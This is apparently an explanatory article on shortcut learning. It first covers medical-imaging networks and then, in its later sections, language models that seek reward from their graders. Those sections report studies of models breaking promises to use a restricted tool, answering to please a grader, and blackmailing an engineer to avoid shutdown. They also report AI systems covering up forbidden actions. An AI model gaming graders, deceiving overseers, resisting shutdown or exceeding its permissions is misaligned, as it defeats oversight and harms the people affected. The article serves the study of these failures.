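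| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on new patients from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but they did not improve on patients from Indiana. The loss and the network stayed the same, so the data must explain the difference. The Indiana test had only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes its scores imprecise, so the apparent decline there is less certain than the gain at the other two hospitals.

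A network can use a shortcut and still learn other things. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. It may have learned more about pneumonia, as well as about hospitals, from the larger and more varied training set.

A network trained and used at a single hospital could still learn shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

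### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on an X-ray

During the pandemic, many research groups built networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated a common way of assembling the training data, taking 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A second dataset came from hospitals in one region of Spain, but its positive and negative images were also from separate collections.

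In a later version of the study, reprinted in DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from their own sources and 0.70 on images from the first dataset. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over chance. Nine other network designs, including three made specifically for detecting COVID-19, had the same problem.

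To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each image most affected the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the lettering that marks the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped this lettering between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect.

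Cropping the images to the central 75 percent, which removed the lettering, did not improve performance on outside data, probably because the networks could use other cues. Training on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period raised the AUC on outside images from 0.70 to 0.80, although the training set was only about a twentieth as large. Janizek told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new architectures made little difference compared with better data.

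Even the remaining 0.76 on outside data could come partly from shortcuts that also work there. In both of the original datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive cases, and a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at an unfamiliar hospital. Some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets, and a network can recognise those at an unfamiliar hospital too.

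### Later medical audits

Some shortcuts would work at almost any hospital but still make a diagnostic system useless. DeGrave describes audits which found that networks trained to identify a collapsed lung had learned to detect the drain that doctors insert after diagnosing it. Zech and colleagues had warned that such a network could miss the patients who need it most, who have arrived at an emergency department and don't have a drain yet.

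DeGrave also describes a skin-cancer system, approved for sale in Europe, that relied partly on the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators established this by comparing the system's output on photographs taken before and after they drew the marking on the patient, which form a counterfactual pair. DeGrave's own audits found that skin-image systems used many of the features dermatologists use, but often used irrelevant ones as well, such as traces of how the photograph was taken.

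More recent work also audits the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) applied networks that respond to one known cue, such as image sharpness, to several collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the cue predicts the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, while three collections curated by medical professionals showed none of the shortcuts tested. This method can find only cues for which someone has built a detector.

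*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. The paper presents free software that checks a collection of X-rays before training and flags images for a person to review. Such software could have caught the reversed emergency images at Mount Sinai, but it cannot show which cues a trained network uses.

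### Pursuing the goal or pursuing the grade

Test scores can also mislead for language and vision-language models, as when a model improved on the geometry questions without seeing any diagrams in training. A more capable model may be able to take another shortcut, working out what its grader (a checking program, a reward model or a person's test) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the intended goal behaves exactly like one that pursues the grade, much as running right and seeking the coin looked the same in CoinRun.

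*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the second disposition *reward-seeking*. In one example, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

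Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward, and either can occur without the other. For example, a model can learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes that good behaviour will be rewarded.

How often a model writes about its grader is a poor measure of reward-seeking. A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, and its written reasoning doesn't always match what it does.

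Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes and measure how its behaviour responds. They fine-tune it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers, because a model may distrust a claim that appears only in its prompt. Changing one belief would not be enough to show that the model is seeking reward. If a model is trained on documents saying that the grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way to process lists in Python) and then writes more of them, it may be seeking reward. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or the mentions in the documents may simply have made it more likely to use them.

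The researchers therefore train two copies of the same model. One copy reads that the grader prefers list comprehensions while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy reads the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $f$ is the feature, here list comprehensions, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses it rather than its opposite. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other authority prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. A model that likes comprehensions whatever anyone prefers has a gap of zero, and a model that sides with the other authority has a negative gap.

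Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions, or *checkpoints*, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and had no safety training. On three matters of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and a fictional EU regulation. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader specifically, not to authorities in general.

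The same thing happened with honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often two checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
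|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite, so obedience to its developers does not explain the late checkpoint's 9 percent. The result shows how a safety test can mislead. If both checkpoints expected the test to reward honesty, the late one would look more honest than the earlier one, even though it broke its promise far more often when it expected dishonesty to be rewarded.

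The measurement passed two checks on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The safety group Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. Its average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues trained three other copies of gpt-oss-120b to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy favoured.

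Those three copies were made with supervised fine-tuning, so a model can learn to side with the grader without a policy gradient. The o3 results show that reward-seeking grew during one reinforcement learning run, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. But no matching run trained the same starting model on good answers to the same tasks with cross-entropy. The growth could therefore come from the policy gradient, from tasks whose graders were easy to guess, or from the model's increasing ability to reason about its training.

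Signs of awareness in other models are harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. The finding does not show how often this awareness changed the model's behavior.

### Alignment training that stops at the test

Developers can also make a test score misleading by training on examples that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

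| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

All the added examples showed good behaviour, but those in which the model simply declined to do wrong had only a small effect. Examples in which it also explained why it declined worked much better. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. This data still worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with less than a twentieth of the text.

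The difference was larger in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations than the test. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training used the broader methods.

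This fits a shortcut, in which a model behaves well when a situation looks like the familiar test. But Kutasov and colleagues did not identify a cue that triggered the good behaviour, so the model may just have learned a narrow skill. They did find that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name, although the name had no bearing on what was right. They suggest that under another name the model falls back on how AIs behave in the stories in its pretraining data.

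To change those expectations, they trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A large, well-constructed set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the texts did not resemble the test. The reduction persisted through later reinforcement learning.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, even though the topic was still ethical advice. Rewriting may have improved the reasoning, but it could also have changed the tone, the level of detail and the advice itself.

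The loss seems to have mattered less than the data. Most of these comparisons used only supervised fine-tuning, so the loss cannot explain why different datasets gave different results. Kutasov and colleagues also report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack if its training tasks encouraged it.

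Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to anticipate how its training will shape a model's alignment. Anticipating this is hard partly because the outcome also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values.
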